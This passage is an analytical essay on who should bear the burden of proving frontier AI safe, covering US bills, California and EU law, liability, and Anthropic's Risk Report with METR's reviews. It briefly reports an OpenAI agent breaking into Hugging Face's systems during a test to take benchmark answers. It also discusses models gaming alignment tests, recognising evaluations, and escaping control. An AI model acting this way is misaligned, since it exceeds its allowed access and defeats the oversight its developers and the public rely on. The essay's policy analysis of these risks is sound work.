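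Under this plan, a model would reach the market unless officials acted against it, so the duty of care is less precautionary than it sounds. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about who would run the tests. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December, and the draft was not one of them.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the House of Representatives in July 2026. As introduced, the bill places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Independent verification organisations would assess whether these developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion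 in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Sunstein wanted regulators to make much the same comparison.

The July text would license evaluators rather than models. If a model that an evaluator had verified fell short, the evaluator would lose its licence unless it could show that it had found the problem and that the developer had not carried out its recommendations. This rule explicitly reverses the burden of proof, but it applies to the evaluators. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

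Some consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of these proposals. Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer had produced a discussion draft by early December. Maloy wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" before any wide release. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities.

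The SAFE draft splits the burden of proof between developers and the Secretary. Developers must comply with standards fixed in advance, one of the options Sachs suggested, and the Secretary must have grounds to block a model. If a model's test results were ambiguous, whether it was blocked might depend on how officials had worded the standards. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

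### Rules that leave the burden with the government

The AI laws now in force rely much more on disclosure. Under California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, the largest developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model, and notify the state of serious incidents. A company breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework, but it does not have to convince anyone that its model is safe. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that New York and Illinois also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

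In November 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing at every stage and have the power to shut down a model in an emergency. Newsroom America reports that the state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

The European Union's AI Act does not require prior approval for general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can restrict a model after its release. The Act does reverse the burden of proof on whether a model belongs in this category. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations does, and a developer who disagrees must argue otherwise. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also send the Commission a report on each model explaining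 why they consider its risks acceptable. This resembles a safety case, but the company can release the model without waiting for the Commission to accept the report.

Anthropic's draft bill would put a heavy burden on the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text, which the company confirmed. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report any such danger to the Commerce Department.

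Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". The draft would allow the release of a model whose dangers were serious but uncertain, a case in which the strong precautionary principle calls for restriction.

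| Proposal or law | Trigger | Default | Required showing | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence (public appeal) | Any attempt to build superintelligence | Prohibition | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public support | Unspecified |
| Hawaii SB 2923 (stalled in committee) | Any AI product | No deployment before the developer submits proof | Safety, with a higher burden for riskier products | A state office, with no clear duty to approve or reject |
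| MONITOR Act (announced December 2026) | An advanced model | No release without approval | Enough to win approval, after independent verification | A new federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A frontier model, before internal or public use | Release if the model meets the standards and nobody blocks it | Developer: compliance. Government: unacceptable danger | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary |
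| FRONTIER Act (revised since July 2026) | A frontier model from a very large developer | Release, subject to a blocking power | Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk (July text) | Licensed private evaluators, with a federal regulator above them |
| Senate draft (no text by mid-September 2026) | A model with the most advanced capabilities | Release unless the government blocks it | Government: the model is unsafe | The government, then a federal court |
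| California SB 53 (in force) | A frontier model | Release | Disclosure only | Nobody before release |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | A model with systemic risk | Release | Developer: testing and mitigation | The European Commission, which can intervene later |
| Anthropic's draft (reported October 2026) | Imminent risk above a set threshold | Release | Government: that the risk exists | The federal government, using evaluators' reports |

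### The principle by name

Hawaii's bill adopts the precautionary principle by name and makes it binding on the new office. Its definition shifts the burden of proof to innovators and requires regulation whenever an activity creates "a substantial possible risk", even if the evidence is speculative. This is very close to the version Sunstein constructed in order to attack the principle, but it adds the word "substantial" and omits his clause about high economic costs. His objection that regulation can also create such risks therefore applies to the bill. An AI tool that detects tumours might miss some, but keeping it out of hospitals also creates a substantial possible risk to health. The bill also requires the office to balance safety against innovation, without explaining how that fits the definition.

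The EU's Code of Practice also names the precautionary principle, in a recital about risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, but the recital does not shift the burden of proof to developers. The Statement on Superintelligence and the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release both have the structure of a strong precautionary rule, though neither names the principle.

International law offers another possible basis for precaution. States must take reasonable care that activities under their control do not seriously damage other countries, and in 2011 an international tribunal treated precaution as part of that duty for deep-sea mining. A lawyer could argue that governments therefore already must take precautions against dangerous AI, although this would stretch a rule that courts developed for environmental harm. The argument would also fall short of the strong principle.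 In Argentina's case against Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river, the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not in itself reverse the burden of proof.

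## Objections to putting the burden on AI developers, and the evidence on them

### Can a developer show that a model is safe?

Bronwyn Howell argues in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024) that risk management derived from the precautionary principle does not suit general-purpose AI models. A drug company tests one compound, usually for one disease, in patients whom doctors can monitor, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The same system may write a school essay and then look for security flaws in a bank's software. Howell would rather regulate particular applications case by case.

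Her colleague Daniel Lyons developed the point in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). A drug's chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and an almost unlimited range of inputs. Even developers with full access to their models cannot stop them from making things up. Lyons doubts that officials could do better, and thinks a government certificate would give people a false sense of security.

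If nobody can show that a model is safe, putting the burden on developers amounts to a ban. Supporters of the strong principle can reply that there is reason to wait if a company cannot tell whether its product will cause a catastrophe. The reply is much weaker for ordinary errors, which users can find and developers can fix. But a developer would not have to predict everything a model might do. It might only have to show that the model could not help a novice make a biological weapon, and a model could pass that test while still inventing court cases. Drugs are not fully predictable either, and Howell notes that monitoring continues after approval because nobody can anticipate every effect.

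Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a good example of the evidence a developer can now offer. Its section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) resembles a safety case. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment has gone unnoticed, the company thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

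In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from that internal version.

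Whether Anthropic would have met a burden of proof therefore depends on the standard. A regulator who required only that a catastrophe be unlikely could have approved the models on METR's best guess, but one who required confidence that the models were not misaligned would have refused. Even the first regulator could not have used that argument for long, because it depends on the models' limited capabilities and so weakens as models improve. Howell's objection is too strong for the models of July 2026, but it may apply better to later models.

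Her alternative, rules for particular applications such as medicine or law, also would not cover a model that is helping its developer build the next one. Anthropic thinks that most kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use of its models inside the company than through customers' use.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to game them. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, since most company claims are too vague to confirm or refute. A burden of proof would give developers a reason to pay for such research, as Sachs argued about chemicals,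 but someone would still have to decide which results were good enough.

### Which mistake costs more?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, objects to making restriction the default. It argued, when announcing its 2019 report *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should encourage them and add guardrails where necessary. The report lists ten harms of precaution, including slower development, higher prices and lost ground against China. These are real harms of wrongly restricting AI, but listing them cannot show that they outweigh the harms of wrongly permitting it.

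Adam Thierer, a leading advocate of "permissionless innovation", argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that people learn by trial and error, so a rule against trials also prevents them from discovering faults that no regulator foresaw. He would put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an innovation. But he accepts strict precaution for some harms, including irreversible and catastrophic ones, and thinks autonomous weapons already warrant it. His disagreement with people who want frontier models licensed is thus partly about whether those models should be treated like weapons or like ordinary software.

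The economist Kim Kaivanto says in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) that the extreme version of each principle allows no trade-offs against one value, as if losing it were infinitely bad. The weak versions are compatible, because they both require regulators to consider the losses from both wrongful restriction and wrongful permission. Using signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding when to act on noisy evidence, he shows that a regulator should restrict or permit at once if one expected loss is far larger than the other. Between those extremes, the regulator should wait and monitor. This middle range narrows as the science becomes less able to distinguish harmful products from safe ones.

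The basic comparison takes only a little algebra. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a model is harmful. Let *H* be the harm if the regulator permits a harmful model, and *B* the benefit people forgo if the regulator restricts a safe one. Restriction has the lower expected cost when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose that *H* is 99 times *B* (all numbers in this example are invented). The threshold is then 1/100, so restriction is better whenever the chance of harm is above 1%, and clearly better at 2%. A developer who had to show acceptable safety would have to get the chance of harm below 1%.

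If restriction itself brings a 1.5% chance of the same harm, perhaps because a less careful rival takes the lead, the expected loss from restricting rises by 0.015 × 99*B*, or 1.485*B*.

| Case | Expected cost of permission | Expected cost of restriction | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction creates no new danger | 1.98*B* | 0.98*B* | Restrict |
| Restriction brings a 1.5% chance of the same harm | 1.98*B* | 0.98*B* + 1.485*B* = 2.465*B* | Permit |

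The two options break even when the added danger is about 1%. Sunstein was right that a restriction's own risks can change which option is better. But his paralysis argument does not work against a rule that sets a threshold after counting the risks on both sides, because comparing those risks gives a definite choice in each case.

A burden of proof is hard to apply to the risk that a worse developer will take the place of one that is refused approval. If developers had to provide evidence only about their own models, the regulator could miss this risk even when it was large enough to change the decision. If they could also argue that someone worse would replace them, every developer would do so, and officials would have to judge companies that had not applied for approval.

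In the essay *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock give reasons to take the risks of restriction seriously. They expect authoritarian states to continue AI research whatever democracies do. They also think that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it could allow a catastrophe that it would have prevented. They do not quantify either effect. Kaivanto cites theoretical work in which competing teams neglect safety to win a race. A rule might ease that pressure if it bound every team, but binding only one might just change which team wins.

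A short delay also forfeits less of the benefit than a ban. If waiting a year would forfeit a tenth of *B* and settle whether the model was harmful, the threshold in the first case would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. If nobody learned anything during the year, the regulator would face the same choice at the end of it, which is a problem for any pause without a research programme.

Kaivanto does not think his model can be applied to general-purpose AI models themselves, because nobody can list all their uses or, therefore, estimate all the costs. He also expects interest groups to fight over the numbers. The calculation is still useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who favours restriction at a 2% risk and someone who opposes it may agree about the model and disagree only about its rivals.

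### Who holds the power to refuse?

Officials with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against companies the government dislikes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that approval powers invite political retaliation. He thinks the danger is especially great for AI because people use it to write and create, so controlling models can become a way to control expression.

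Londoño based much of his case on the export controls that removed Anthropic's Fable and Mythos from public use in June. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States, and Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. The company said it had tested them with officials beforehand and received assurances that they were safe. Londoño said the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Fable returned with tighter guardrails after private negotiations, and he complained that nobody knew what had made it too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough.

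The episode shows that officials can restrict a model without public standards, but it does not establish that they meant to punish Anthropic. It is also weak evidence against licensing, because the government acted without a licensing law. Londoño dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's approach but thinks the informal system is worse in some ways. He wants Congress to set limits by law, and he values published reasons and a chance to appeal.

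Those safeguards would help less under a strong precautionary rule than if the government had to prove danger. A gap in the developer's safety case would be reason enough to refuse a model, and METR's review suggests a critic can find gaps even when the risk is probably low. A court might struggle to tell an honest refusal from a vindictive one. Published standards would make the difference easier to see if officials applied them to every company in the same way, but Cotra thinks the science is not ready for detailed safety standards. A legislature could set the procedure now, including deadlines and written reasons, and leave the technical requirements open to revision.

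Lyons worries that licensing would protect the biggest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval more easily than a startup can. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Lyons does not doubt Altman's sincerity about safety, but points out that regulated firms often benefit from having fewer competitors. A size threshold like the one in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would meet much of this objection, though the cost of crossing it could still discourage a medium-sized firm from growing.

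Independent judges might reduce both political and commercial influence, but they need protection from the companies as well as from the government. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

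METR's work for Anthropic supports part of this criticism. Anthropic could veto the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. It redacted far more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

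That reason may be sincere, and it is also a safety reason if faster rivals would be dangerous. But readers then have to trust the evaluators' judgement on evidence that, according to METR, often had several plausible interpretations. A public agency with a legal right to the documents could not be denied access to them. It would still have to keep some evidence secret, and its head might answer to the politicians Londoño distrusts.

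### Is it enough to pay for the harm afterwards?

Lyons would leave developers free to release their models and let injured people sue. Each case would show which designs and uses cause real injuries, and the industry could build standards from the results. He also trusts companies to restrain themselves when the stakes are high. His example is Anthropic's decision in April 2026, which no law required, to withhold Mythos from general release. The model could find and exploit security flaws, and Anthropic shared it with a small group of companies so that they could strengthen their defences.

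Two months after Lyons wrote, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The reported loss was fairly benign, since the agent took only the answers to a benchmark. But OpenAI did not realise that it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, and a company cannot use its superior knowledge of a model if it does not know what the model is doing. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), the Duke law professor Keith Porcaro counts at least four breaches in all.

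Porcaro also wants to use the courts, but under a stricter rule. Most American injury claims require the victim to show negligence, or a failure to take reasonable care. But someone who carries out an unusually dangerous activity, such as blasting with dynamite, generally pays for the resulting harm however careful they were. Porcaro would treat advanced AI the same way and might make both the company hosting a model and the model's user liable for the whole loss. Juries would then not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

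Under the strict liability Porcaro proposes, victims would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove who caused the harm. Courts have also traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that risk physical injury or property damage, so a claim over stolen data might fail. Porcaro acknowledges this obstacle, and also that his proposal does not address existential risk.

Neither kind of liability works well if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. If a firm worth $500 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $50 billion. But the owners can lose no more than the value of the firm, so their expected loss is only $5 billion. They have too little reason to spend on safety, even if every victim would win in court. Insurance or a bond of the kind Costanza proposed could narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover the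 collapse of a large economy, and nobody can compensate the dead. Liability is therefore a plausible alternative to prior approval for fraud and most data breaches, but not for the catastrophes that motivate the strong principle in AI.

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for such dangers without restricting developers yet. Under their strategy of "radical optionality", a government would hire experts, secure access to information about advanced models and give its agencies flexible legal powers to use if a serious danger became clear. Because building this capacity takes years, they want governments to start now and spend almost without limit, even on measures with a 95% chance of being wasted.

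They argue that governments regulate unfamiliar technology badly and find it hard to repeal their mistakes. They cite a 1992 American home audio recording law that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also think their plan is more politically feasible than a ban. Much of the plan would be useful under any of the rules discussed here, since an agency without experts cannot judge a safety case or prove that a model is dangerous.

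It is difficult to decide when to intervene. Development continues until officials do, so in practice the government has to recognise the danger first. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that people tend to underestimate exponential change, as they note energy forecasters did with solar power for more than a decade. Even well-informed evaluators can be unsure whether a warning sign has appeared. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But despite extensive access to private data, they could say only that it was "plausible" the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government that waited for certainty could miss its chance to act, and acting on plausible warnings would already be a form of precaution.
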